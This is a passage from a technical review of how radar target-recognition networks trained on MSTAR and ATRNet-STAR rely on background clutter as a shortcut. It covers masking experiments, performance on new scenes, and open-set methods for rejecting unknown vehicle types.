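SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean target / mean clutter)

In the training chips, the average SCR runs from 9.3 dB for the BTR70 to 16.7 dB for the ZSU23-4. A BTR70's pixels are on average 2.9 times as bright as its ground, and a ZSU23-4's are 6.9 times as bright. Each type's average in the test chips is within 0.7 dB of its training average, while the averages of different types span more than 7 dB. SCR alone therefore narrows down the type considerably, and it works as well in the test set as in training.

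Texture is the pattern of bright and dark points in the ground. Li and colleagues note that the height, density and moisture of the grass affect the echo, so the texture can differ from one vehicle's patch of ground to the next.

SCR depends on the vehicle as well as the ground. A vehicle that reflects twice as strongly on the same grass has an SCR 6 dB higher, and a network that used this difference would be using a real property of the vehicle. The published averages don't show how much of the spread in SCR comes from the fields and how much from the vehicles, partly because the software that converted the radar data to JPEG images rescaled the brightness. Either way, SCR is an unreliable cue, because the same vehicle has a different SCR on wet soil or tall grass.

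To test whether SCR causes the reliance on clutter, Li and colleagues removed it as a clue. For each training chip they drew a new ratio SCR′ at random from the same 3 dB range for every type, for example 11 to 14 dB, and multiplied the clutter pixels by

*α* = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

If a BTR70 chip starts at 9.3 dB and the value drawn for it is 12.3 dB, *α* is 0.71 and its ground becomes darker. If a ZSU23-4 chip starts at 16.7 dB and the value drawn is 12.7 dB, *α* is 1.58 and its ground becomes brighter. The vehicle, the shadow and the texture of the grass stay the same. Li and colleagues then trained all eight networks on chips altered this way and computed the shares again.

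The clutter share fell from 36% to 7% in A-ConvNet and from 27% to 11% in AM-CNN. It changed much less in the larger networks, with drops from 39% to 37% in ResNet-34, from 38% to 36% in ResNet-50 and from 50% to 45% in ConvNeXt-Tiny. The two smallest networks had apparently used the ground mostly for its brightness. The larger ones still used the ground when its brightness was no longer informative, presumably for its texture.

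Li and colleagues link the high clutter share to network size, arguing that a network with more parameters can memorise more texture. That is plausible, but comparing eight networks of different designs can't establish it, as they partly acknowledge. The three largest were also pre-trained on photographs, unlike the small ones. This pre-training probably doesn't explain the high clutter share, because for ConvNeXt-Tiny, at least, the same kind of pre-training reduced the reliance on clutter and raised test accuracy from 55% to 98%.

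After re-weighting, all eight networks lost between 3 and 15 points of accuracy on the test set. The test chips still had their original brightness, so their ground no longer matched the ground in training. The experiment is a good test of what causes the reliance, but re-weighting is less useful as a remedy.

Peng and colleagues instead trained networks on unaltered chips and changed the brightness of the ground in the test chips. Darkening the ground by 3 dB, to 71% of its brightness, lowered the six networks' accuracy by 24 to 63 points, and brightening it by 3 dB lowered it by 35 to 73 points. Nothing else in the chips changed and no region was missing, so the usual objection to masking doesn't apply. For scale, darkening a BTR70's ground by 3 dB gives it an SCR of about 12.4 dB, close to the T72's normal value of 12.0 dB.

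The SCR figures may also explain the strange result for the D7. The D7 and the ZSU23-4 have the darkest ground relative to the vehicle, and they are the only two types that Belloni's network still recognised well with the clutter hidden, at 87% and 99%. Hiding the clutter sets the ground to black, so if the network had learned that very dark ground means one of these two types, it would tend to give their names to any vehicle shown this way. That would explain why it recognised the D7 well from the target alone but badly once the ground reappeared without the shadow. The ZSU23-4's 99% could then be partly a default answer, like the ZIL131's, even though it looks like the clearest case of a network relying on the vehicle. Filling the ground with noise at each chip's own average brightness would show how much of the 99% remains without that cue.

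## Retraining without the vehicle, and moving to new scenes

A masking test blacks out part of each chip given to a trained network, and some of the lost accuracy comes from the unfamiliar black area itself. Retraining avoids this problem because the researcher blacks out the same region in the training and test chips. The new network trains on thousands of chips with the black area, so it is no longer unfamiliar. A background-only control blacks out the vehicle, and a target-only control blacks out everything around it.

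The drawback is that the result describes a different network. Suppose each of ten vehicle types stands on its own field, and a network trained on whole chips has learned to identify the types purely from the vehicles' echoes. A second network, trained on the ground alone, could still identify all ten because the fields differ. Its score would be the same if the first network had relied entirely on the fields. Background-only accuracy therefore measures how much information the ground carries about the vehicle type, not how much a network trained on whole chips uses that information.

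A low score would be more conclusive than a high one. If no network could identify the vehicle from the ground alone better than by chance, the ground alone couldn't serve as a shortcut. A network might still combine it with the vehicle, for example to correct for the radar's gain. A high score shows only that the shortcut is available, not that a network trained on the full images uses it.

### Twenty years of warnings about MSTAR

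Researchers noticed early that MSTAR's training and test images show the same ground. In 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach compared classification results on MSTAR with results on a dataset from the British company QinetiQ, and Schumacher and Schiller published further results on battlefield vehicles in 2005. According to Shaya, both papers attributed high MSTAR scores to this shared ground and warned against expecting similar scores in real conditions. The QinetiQ data made a sensible comparison because, according to Liu and colleagues, its 4,006 images have stronger clutter than MSTAR's and vehicles away from the centre of the chip.

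These papers appeared years before deep networks became dominant in the field, so the shortcut is not limited to deep networks. Template matching, a much older method, stores the training chips and gives each test chip the type of the stored chip it most resembles. A 400-pixel vehicle takes up 2.4% of a 128 by 128 chip, so if the comparison covers the whole chip, the remaining pixels can easily determine the match.

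*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), lists this correlation among MSTAR's deficiencies and notes that it allows high recognition rates even when the target is absent. Many groups responded by cropping the chips, in some cases from 128 by 128 pixels to 64 by 64. The survey points out that this makes published accuracies hard to compare, because the amount of ground in the input varies between papers.

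In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone. Shaya reports its accuracy as over 40%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten types. This was strong evidence of a shortcut, but it had little effect on how people used the benchmark. One reason may be that, as Li and colleagues point out, a network that overfits to the clutter loses hardly any accuracy on the standard test.

### Background-only and target-only networks

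Shaya's 2026 preprint repeats the clutter experiment with modern networks and extends it to ATRNet-STAR. Most of the runs use ConvNeXt-Small, starting from weights learned on photographs. Shaya trained it separately on four kinds of input:

- the whole chip
- the chip with a square around the vehicle set to zero
- the square alone, with everything outside it set to zero
- a map of which pixels the background-only mask leaves visible, with no radar image at all

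Each experiment uses the same square size for every chip. On MSTAR the square measures 96 pixels for the background-only result below and 64 pixels for the target-only result. On ATRNet-STAR it measures 80 pixels for both. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. It also includes SARATR-X, the radar foundation model.

| Input | MSTAR, ConvNeXt | MSTAR, SARATR-X | ATRNet-STAR, ConvNeXt | ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X |
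|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1 | 99.1 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| Target only | 98.5 | – | 87.3 | – |
| Mask position only | – | – | 5.2 | – |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The ATRNet-STAR figures are for the official matched split, SOC-40. Shaya's 90.8% on whole chips is lower than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues reported for ConvNeXt, because Shaya capped the training data at 800 chips per vehicle model. Shaya applied the cap to every input, so it doesn't distort the comparison between inputs.

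On MSTAR, the network scored only 0.6 percentage points higher with the whole chip than with the central square, a difference of about 19 of the 3,203 test chips. The outer ground adds little to the benchmark score, even though most of that score is attainable from the outer ground alone.

The ATRNet-STAR result matters more, since the dataset was meant to be free of MSTAR's link between vehicle and ground. With the vehicle blanked out, ConvNeXt still identified the right one of 40 vehicle models in 63.3% of chips, 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The way Liu and colleagues collected the images probably explains this. They moved the vehicles around, but not often, because each move took time and money. In the sandstone scene, every vehicle model has exactly 384 chips, one for each combination of 12 azimuths, 4 depression angles, 2 frequency bands and 4 polarizations. That is what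 parking each vehicle on a single spot would produce. If each vehicle had its own spot in each of the five scenes, a network could still learn to identify it from the background, so the variety of scenes would not help much.

A background-only score is also a lower bound on the information in the ground, because a better network might extract more. Shaya trained a small network from scratch on the MSTAR chips with the central 96 pixels blank, and it scored 61.8%. On the same pixels, ConvNeXt scored 73.3% and SARATR-X scored 79.2%. The vehicle and background cues can also be close in strength. The small network scored 80.6% on whole chips, 78.9% on the central 48-pixel square and 75.6% with that square removed.

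Shaya's image preparation lowers the bound further. Before training, Shaya stretched the contrast of each chip between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its visible pixels. In a background-only chip, this removes most of the information about how bright the ground was. With no vehicle to compare against either, the network cannot use the signal-to-clutter ratio, which the smallest networks of Li and colleagues had used heavily. The 73.3% must therefore come almost entirely from the texture and layout of the ground. A network trained on whole chips can use the brightness cue as well.

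### What the masks let through

The target-only chips also contain background. In ATRNet-STAR, each one keeps an 80-pixel square, but the median box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45 pixels. For a vehicle of that size, 68% of the square lies outside the box, and the corners of the box contain more ground when the vehicle is at an angle. So the 87.3% comes from the vehicle, much of its shadow and a good deal of nearby ground. The same applies to the 98.5% on MSTAR.

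The background-only chips have the opposite problem, since parts of the vehicle's image, most obviously its shadow, may reach past the mask. On MSTAR, where pixels are about 0.2 m apart, a 64-pixel square ends 6.4 m from the vehicle's centre, while the shadow of a vehicle 2.5 m high is 9.3 m long at 15°, so a good part of it stays visible. A 96-pixel square ends at 9.6 m and hides nearly all of it. If the network had depended on the shadow, its accuracy should have dropped a lot with the wider mask, but Shaya found a loss of only 1.6 points. A 112-pixel square leaves only a border 8 pixels wide, which most shadows don't reach. The small network still scored 39.9% on that border, four times the rate for guessing, so the background-only score on MSTAR does come from the ground.

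On ATRNet-STAR this is less certain, because Shaya used only one mask size there. If the pixels are about as far apart as the resolution, the 80-pixel square ends 4.8 to 6 m from the vehicle's centre. At a depression angle of 15°, a car 1.5 m high casts a shadow 5.6 m long, and a truck 3 m high casts an 11 m shadow. At 60° the shadows are short, but layover shifts the top of that truck about 5 m towards the radar. Half of the vehicles also have boxes larger than the median, and any vehicle longer than the square would stick out at both ends. Measuring accuracy at each depression angle, or with a wider mask, would show how much these leaks contribute.

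The mask-position control tests for a different leak, the location of the blank square. ATRNet-STAR's vehicles sit at varying distances from the centre of the chip, and the square follows them. If buses tended to sit nearer the centre than cars, perhaps because a long vehicle can't shift far without leaving the chip, the square's position would help to identify them. A network trained on the mask alone scored 5.2%, compared with 2.5% for guessing, so the mask helps slightly, but far too little to explain the 63.3% score. The control can't rule out help from a shadow or a bumper in the pixels that remain visible. MSTAR doesn't need this control because its vehicles are centred and every mask is the same.

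A more serious weakness lies in the official split. Shaya warns that neighbouring views of a vehicle are near-duplicates and refuses to divide chips at random for that reason. But SOC-40, which Shaya used as supplied, is itself a random division, which scatters the four polarizations of a view between training and test. With 70% of the chips in the training set, the probability that at least one of the other three polarizations of a test view landed there is

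1 − 0.3³ = 0.97

Shaya's cap leaves about 30% of all chips for training, which lowers this probability to about 65%. Most test chips therefore show a patch of ground that also appears in the training chips, from the same direction and at the same angle. In two of the four polarizations, the radar transmits in one orientation and receives in the other. These two images should be almost identical, because swapping the orientations hardly changes the echo when the same radar transmits and receives.

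So the 63.3% comes partly from recognizing particular patches from particular directions. Another of Shaya's results supports this. When the training set contained only the sandstone and bare soil scenes, background-only accuracy on held-out chips from those scenes was 75.6%, despite fewer training chips. The held-out chips made up 10% of the set, and if Shaya drew them at random, 99.9% of them had another polarization of the same view in training.

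None of this fixes the SOC-40 benchmark, because every network tested on it has the same advantage. But it does affect how far the 63.3% applies to other data. Splitting the data so that all images of one view stay together would probably give a lower figure, and keeping all images of one parking place together might give a much lower one.

### Pre-training on radar images

ConvNeXt learned its first features from photographs, so a network trained on more radar images might depend less on the ground. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a foundation model on unlabelled images from 14 radar datasets of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other objects. They started from weights learned on photographs and used masked image modelling, which hides patches of an image and trains the network to predict the hidden content from the rest. Speckle makes raw brightness a poor thing to predict,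 so the network predicts edge-like features at several scales instead.

With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 points on ATRNet-STAR, and it scored higher with every random seed. On whole chips, the two networks scored the same or nearly the same. Shaya suggests that masked image modelling teaches a network the texture of terrain because terrain fills most of the hidden patches. This guess is reasonable, but Shaya has not tested it.

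The models in this comparison also differ in more than their pre-training. SARATR-X has a different design, and Shaya trained it on enlarged chips with a different batch size. HiViT pre-trained on photographs would be a better comparison because it has the same basic design as SARATR-X. Liu and colleagues include it in their benchmark, but only on whole chips.

Another reason to doubt the MSTAR figure is that the pre-training collection, which combines most of the public radar datasets, may include MSTAR images or the measured half of SAMPLE, which comes from MSTAR. If so, the network may have been trained on images of some of the same ground before Shaya fine-tuned it. This overlap couldn't explain the advantage on ATRNet-STAR, which came out after SARATR-X.

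The background-only scores don't establish Shaya's conclusion that SARATR-X "leans on the background more". The change of scene gives better evidence of how much the model uses the ground when the vehicle is visible.

### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR's official scene split has 19,584 training chips from sandstone and bare soil and 77,791 test chips from the city, the factory and the woodland. None of the test scenes appear in training, so a network that depends on familiar ground should lose accuracy. Shaya repeated the controls on this split with ConvNeXt and the 80-pixel square. The column for training scenes gives accuracy on the held-out 10%.

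| Input | Training scenes | All new scenes | Factory | City | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% | 23.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Target only | 94.7% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Mask position only | 6.9% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

Background-only accuracy fell to 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% for the mask alone. This drop also suggests that the earlier 75.6% did not come mainly from shadows and vehicle parts outside the mask. If it had, we would expect background-only accuracy to keep about a third of its value, as target-only accuracy did, and fall only to about 25%. Most of the background signal therefore came from the particular places where the vehicles had stood.

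The 8-point gap between whole chips and target-only chips is ten times the standard deviation between runs. It appears in all three new scenes, though it is only 4 points in the woodland. The extra ground helped by 2 to 4 points on matched data but did harm in the new scenes. Shaya thinks the ground misleads the network. A network that had learned to associate a patch of sandstone with a particular truck would indeed get false cues from a car park.

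Two other explanations are possible. Walls, kerbs and trees could disturb even a network that had never learned a shortcut, because sandstone and bare soil have nothing like them. The contrast stretch may also contribute. In a whole chip, any very bright object larger than about 164 pixels, or 1% of the chip, sets the top of the brightness scale, so a bright wall in the corner makes the vehicle darker. Shaya computed the scale for target-only chips from the central square alone, so the wall has no effect there. Some of the 8 points may therefore come from steadier brightness rather than the loss of a false cue. Stretching the whole chip by the percentiles of the central square would separate the two effects.

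SARATR-X did no better, scoring 16.8% on whole chips from the new scenes and 26.1% on target-only chips. Removing the background raised its score by 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 for ConvNeXt. The difference between these gains is well within run-to-run variation, so there is no clear sign that SARATR-X uses the ground more than ConvNeXt when the vehicle is visible.

For comparison, all ten networks in the official results of Liu and colleagues took whole chips as input. LDSF and MS-CVNet used complex images, which keep the phase of each echo as well as its strength.

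| Network | Matched split (SOC-40) | All new scenes | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% | 26.3% |
| MS-CVNet | 80.9% | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| VGG16 | 88.8% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 91.7% | 18.0% | 5.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.6% | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| HiViT | 86.8% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
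| ViT | 76.4% | 12.9% | 2.0% |

The two best networks on the matched split came fifth and seventh in the new scenes. HDANet, which learns to mark the vehicle's pixels as well as name the vehicle, did best there. Liu and colleagues credit this extra task, and the phase information in LDSF and MS-CVNet, with helping those networks separate vehicles from clutter. The woodland results fit that explanation, since no other network exceeded 7% there. Shaya's target-only ConvNeXt came within 3 points of HDANet overall without any change to its design, which also suggests that clutter is part of the problem.

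However, these results depend a lot on how each group trained its networks. Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 22.8% on whole chips, and Liu's scored 16.5% on the same test set. In the woodland, they scored 20.0% and 4.2%. The two groups' results also rank ConvNeXt and SARATR-X in opposite orders. The 8-point effect is reliable because Shaya trained both kinds of input in the same way, but comparing scores between the groups shows very little.

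### Why most of the loss remains

Whole-chip accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones, and target-only accuracy fell by 64. Blanking out the surroundings therefore removed only about a seventh of the loss. The 8-point gain measures only the background interference that a mask can remove, although Shaya describes it as a direct measure of the interference Liu and colleagues had suspected. The remaining loss is much larger and could have several causes.

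The simplest is the ground inside the mask. The vehicle fills only about a third of the target-only square, so a network trained on these squares can still learn the patch of sandstone around each truck. Shaya's target-only result then reflects only partial removal of the shortcut, and a mask that followed the vehicle's outline might recover more. But such a mask would bring back the problem that the outline alone can identify the vehicle. A 56-pixel square would be a compromise, though it would cut off the larger trucks.

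The vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues show that buildings can hide them and treetops can lay over onto them. A mask around the vehicle cannot remove these effects. This could explain why blanking the surroundings helped least in the woodland, although the woodland also contains only 11 of the 40 models. Even on open ground, a different surface changes how the radar signal bounces between the vehicle and the ground, an effect Camus and colleagues simulated.

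Very heavy obstruction is probably not the main cause of the network's failures, because Liu and colleagues left out vehicles that were too hidden to label. A complete set of city images, with 72 azimuths, four depression angles and four polarizations for each of 40 vehicle models, would have 46,080 chips. The actual set has 41,901, so about 9% are missing, presumably including many of the most heavily obstructed vehicles. The network still failed on more than two thirds of the remaining chips.

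The viewing direction also changes in this split, although the benchmark calls it a change of scene. The training scenes have one image every 30° of azimuth, and the city has one every 5°. Even if every training direction also appears in the city, five sixths of the city images show the vehicle from a direction between two training views. When Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on one 60° sector and tested it on the next, with no change of scene, it scored 26.2%. The gaps in the scene split are much smaller, at most 15° from the nearest training view, but they could still lower accuracy considerably.

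The factory images are also 30° apart, so they offer a check. If the city's extra directions were the main difficulty, target-only accuracy should be much higher at the factory, but it was 32.5% there and 30.2% in the city. Azimuth is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The check is weak, though, because the vehicles may have faced different directions at the factory, and the city images cover only one of the two frequency bands.

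For the same reason, the 97% and 95% accuracies on the training scenes are too high to use as a baseline. The held-out chips from those scenes probably had near-duplicates in the training set that matched both the vehicle and the ground. Accuracy on a new view in an old scene would be lower, so the change of scene accounts for only part of the drop.

A shortage of training images probably doesn't explain much. In Shaya's experiments on depression angle, ConvNeXt had only 230 chips per vehicle model, including the held-out ones, and still scored 83% to 89% on held-out chips at the same angle. The scene split provides at least 384 per model. But nearly all of these chips show a vehicle on one or two surfaces with nothing around it, and more chips like these would not prepare a network for a street.

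When Peng and colleagues pasted new ground into MSTAR chips, they left the vehicles' pixels unchanged, so the entire drop in accuracy came from the ground and the seam. Shaya cites a similar experiment by Geng and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Networks trained on only the central square of MSTAR chips should keep most of their 98.5% accuracy, because most of the pasted ground would be outside that square, but a real change of scene also alters the vehicle's image.

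ATRNet-STAR contains the images for a cleaner experiment. Eleven vehicle models appear on both sandstone and bare soil, with 384 chips of each model on each surface. The depression angles, frequency bands and polarizations are the same, and no buildings or trees are in the way. A network could be trained to recognize the 11 models from whole chips on sandstone, then tested on bare soil. Little else would change besides the ground, its effect on the vehicle's own echoes, and any difference in the direction the vehicles faced. Running the same test on target-only chips would show how much of the loss in accuracy came from the surroundings.

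## What happens when the vehicle type is unknown to the classifier

A classifier's accuracy drops when a known vehicle appears on new ground. The reverse can also occur, when an unseen vehicle type appears on familiar ground. A classifier that relies on the background may then report a type from its training data instead of "unknown".

The error would start in training, where each known type appears on its own ground and the network learns to raise that type's score when that ground is present. If a vehicle of an unknown type is later parked on the same field, or on one with similar texture and brightness, the ground raises the known type's score even though the new vehicle's echoes don't fit that type. If the score rises far enough, the software reports the known type, and the analyst gets no hint that the vehicle is new.

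The experiments on MSTAR support the part of this argument about training. Networks can identify most MSTAR vehicles from the ground alone, and changing only the brightness of the ground changes many of their answers. Whether the same cue affects an unseen vehicle depends on its location. Ground cues from ATRNet-STAR's training scenes were almost useless in new scenes, so they seem to be specific to particular places. The risk is probably greatest at a site the radar has imaged before, such as a depot where a new vehicle replaces an old one.

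### A worked example

A network converts its scores *s* into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose there are ten known types, and each type's score is the evidence from the vehicle plus the evidence from the ground. An unseen vehicle looks slightly like all ten, so it adds 0.5 to every score. It stands where the T72 stood in training, and the ground adds 3 to the "T72" score. The probability of "T72" is then

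e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + 9 · e^0.5) = 33.1 / 47.9 = 0.69

Without the ground, each type would get a probability of 0.10. If the software outputs "unknown" whenever the highest probability is below 0.5, it rejects the vehicle on neutral ground but classifies it as a T72 on the T72's ground.

A threshold of 0.9 would prevent this error but cause others. Suppose a real T72 adds 3.5 to its own type's score and 0.5 to each of the other nine scores. The table gives the highest probability in each case.

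| Vehicle | Ground | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Real T72 | the T72's usual ground | 0.98 |
| Real T72 | neutral | 0.69 |
| Real T72 | the BMP2's usual ground | 0.42, tied between T72 and BMP2 |
| Unseen type | the T72's usual ground | 0.69 |
| Unseen type | neutral | 0.10 |

The real T72 on neutral ground and the unseen vehicle on the T72's ground have the same ten scores, 3.5 once and 0.5 nine times, so no rule that uses only these scores can accept one and reject the other. If the network ignored the ground, the top probability would be 0.69 for the real T72 and 0.10 for the unseen vehicle on every ground, and any threshold between the two would work.

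The example assumes that the two kinds of evidence simply add up, but they apparently did not in the network of Belloni and colleagues. If the ground counts towards "T72" only when something like a T72 stands on it, the ground raises the "T72" score of a quite different unseen vehicle by less than in the example.

### How open-set methods reject unknown types

Open-set recognition lets a classifier label an image "unknown" instead of assigning it to a known class. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) numbers the known classes 1 to *K* and uses *K* + 1 for "unknown". The task is difficult because the label *K* + 1 occurs only in the test images, so the classifier has no training examples of it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a closely related task, involves deciding only whether an image belongs to any of the known classes.

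The worked example applies a threshold to the maximum softmax probability, which is the simplest method. It assumes that unknown objects get low probabilities, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes as a common but unreliable assumption. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so they measure how much better one known type fits than the others, not whether any of them fits well. The energy score, ln Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), avoids this normalisation and is larger when the scores themselves are larger. But the T72's ground also raises the unseen vehicle's energy score, from 2.8 on neutral ground to 3.9.

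OpenMax, which researchers have adapted for radar, compares the whole set of scores with the typical set for each type. Giusti, Ghio and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*, set out the procedure:

1. Average the score vectors of each type's training chips.
2. Measure how far those chips lie from their type's average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. This distribution describes how far a genuine member of the type can stray.
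3. For a new chip, measure its distance to each average. The Weibull distribution turns the distance into a number *w*ᵢ between 0 (normal for type *i*) and 1 (too far away).
4. Reduce each score according to *w*ᵢ, and give the total amount removed to a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the reduced scores and the new one.

If all *N* scores take part and type *i* has rank *r*ᵢ, where 1 is the highest score, the last two steps use

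*s*′ᵢ = *s*ᵢ · [1 − *w*ᵢ · (*N* − *r*ᵢ + 1)/*N*]

*s*(unknown) = Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s*′ᵢ)

In one of their examples, a chip's highest scores are 22.4 for the BTR70 and 13.9 for the M2, an American infantry fighting vehicle. The chip is only 5.5 from the BTR70 average, so *w* is 0 and the BTR70 score doesn't change. The reductions to the other scores give "unknown" a score of 14.2, so the BTR70 still has the highest score. Another chip scores 21.0 for the M2 and 16.2 for the BTR70. Softmax would give "M2" a probability of 0.99, well above any usual threshold. But the chip is too far from both averages, 20.3 from the M2's and 19.2 from the BTR70's, so OpenMax removes nearly all of both scores and "unknown" has the highest score, 39.9.

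The ground affects OpenMax through each class's average score vector. If every T72 in training stood on the same field, the T72 average includes that field's contribution. In the worked example, that average is 6.5 for "T72" and 0.5 for each other class. The unseen vehicle's score vector is at a distance of 6 from this average on neutral ground but only 3 on the T72's ground. Whether OpenMax accepts the vehicle as a T72 there depends on how widely the score vectors of the T72 training chips spread around their average as the T72's orientation changes.

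Other methods measure distance in the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the scores. There can be hundreds of them, and vehicle and ground may affect different ones, so these methods can in principle separate cases that have identical scores. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from a type's average feature vector *μ*, which measures each direction in units of its normal variation:

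*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *z* is the chip's feature vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features.

This scaling can make matters worse when the ground never changes in training. Suppose one feature describes the vehicle and another the ground. Among the T72's training chips, the vehicle feature has a standard deviation of 1.5, because the signature changes as the tank turns, while the ground feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. An unseen vehicle on the T72's ground differs from the average by 3 in the vehicle feature, a scaled distance of 2. A real T72 on new ground differs by 3 in the ground feature, a scaled distance of 6. A rejection threshold between 2 and 6 would reject the real T72 and accept the unseen vehicle.

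### Experiments with photographs

The main experiments on this problem use photographs. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They varied *r*, the share of waterbirds shown on water and of landbirds shown on land. At *r* = 0.5, the background is uncorrelated with the type of bird. For unknown images, they used scenes of water and land without birds, and three image collections unrelated to the birds or the backgrounds. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of the known images, then measured what percentage of the unknown images it also accepted. The table gives these percentages for the energy score.

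| Unknown images | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and land scenes | 59.9 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 19.7 | 43.2 | 57.4 |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.3 | 25.5 | 43.9 |

A stronger shortcut made every kind of unknown image harder to reject. But for the water and land scenes, the share accepted rose by 14.5 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 12 to 13 points across the four training runs. The detector also accepted 60% of these scenes when the background was uninformative, so the shortcut isn't the only reason they are hard to reject. The false labels are stronger evidence of the shortcut, because the network called 93.9% of the water scenes waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes landbirds. Both figures would be 50% if the background made no difference.

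The increase for unrelated images was even larger, between 29 and 38 points. The argument about familiar ground doesn't explain this. Perhaps a network with an easy background cue learns less about the birds, and so has fewer features that could help it detect a foreign object.

A scene without a bird is more like an empty field than an unseen vehicle. Another experiment by Ming and colleagues is closer to the unseen-vehicle case. They trained a classifier to tell grey hair from other hair colours in photographs of faces, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. They then used bald men as the unknown class. The detector accepted 71.3% of them, compared with 5.6% to 18.9% of images from the three unrelated collections, and the classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

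They also compared five detection methods. ODIN refines the maximum softmax probability, and the Gram method checks correlations between features. The table again gives the percentage of unknown images accepted, with *r* = 0.7 for the birds.

| Method | Birds, shared background | Birds, unrelated images | Hair, bald men | Hair, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 74.7 | 47.5 | 83.7 | 22.6 |
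| ODIN | 77.3 | 34.1 | 81.1 | 11.5 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 | 71.3 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4 | 0.8 | 78.8 | 2.3 |
| Gram | 58.3 | 0.7 | 81.2 | 3.1 |

The two feature-based methods rejected nearly all unrelated images but accepted most images with the familiar cue. For radar, this means testing a detector on ships or empty sea would reveal little about how it handles an unseen vehicle on a known field.

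Ming and colleagues also prove that such errors can have any level of confidence. Their model has two classes and normally distributed features. The unknown object contributes nothing for or against either class, so the probability of class 1 depends only on the background:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*βb* − ln[*η*/(1 − *η*)]))

Here *b* measures the background, *β* is the weight the classifier gives it, and *η* is the share of training examples in class 1. With equally common classes and *β* = 1, a background of *b* = 1.5 gives a probability of 0.95. Increasing *b* brings the probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof establishes that such inputs exist in the model but doesn't establish how often they occur.

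Collecting training images in several environments, such as several fields, doesn't guarantee that the classifier stops using the ground. The background may look different in each, but some combination of background features can keep the same relation to the class in all of them. In the proof's model, such a combination always exists if there are no more environments than background features and the average backgrounds are linearly independent. Five scenes are far fewer than the texture features a network can compute.

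#### Subtracting the background

Background can also mislead methods that have no classifier. A generative model learns how probable each image is, and a simple detector rejects the improbable ones. Jie Ren and colleagues showed in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) how this fails. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, assigned higher probabilities to MNIST's handwritten digits than to the clothes. The probability depended mostly on how much of the picture was black background, and the digit pictures have more of it.

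They corrected for this with a second model of the background alone. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains that the second model learns from altered training images, which keep the background but lose the object. The new score is the difference between the two logarithms:

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*_b(*x*)

The background cancels out if the image splits cleanly into background and object and both models give the same result for the background. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for separating known from unknown images rose from 0.091 to 0.996.

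Radar chips would probably not show the same large improvement. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background widens the average gap between known and unknown images only if the background model gives the unknown ones higher probabilities. It did so for the digits because they contain more black. An unseen vehicle on the same field as a known one has the same kind of background, so the average gap would stay about the same. The subtraction might still help by removing random variation, since the ground fills most of the chip. But a radar image can't be split cleanly into vehicle and background, because some echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground.

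#### Several averages for each class

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that tries to fix distance-based detection when the training set contains an unknown shortcut. The method starts with the average feature vector, or prototype, of each class. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues point out that this prototype is skewed towards the most common background. If most dogs in the training set stand on grass, the dog prototype lies close to images of grass in general, and a cat on grass may be mistaken for a dog.

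Their method classifies the training images by the nearest prototype and examines the errors. Dogs that it mistakes for wolves may well be the ones standing in snow, so it gives these dogs their own prototype. After one more round of sorting, each class has several prototypes, and an image counts as unknown if it lies far from all of them. On five photographic datasets with strong shortcuts, the method improved AUROC by an average of 4.7% over the next best method and reduced the share of unknown images accepted at the 95% setting by 9.3%. It needs no background labels or retraining.

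The method only works, though, if the training set includes some vehicles on backgrounds unusual for their type. If every T72 stands on one field and every BMP2 on another, the first round of sorting produces few errors, and those are unrelated to the ground. Each type then keeps a single prototype that includes its own field. MSTAR appears to have this problem, while ATRNet-STAR shows each vehicle in several scenes and might include the exceptions the method needs.

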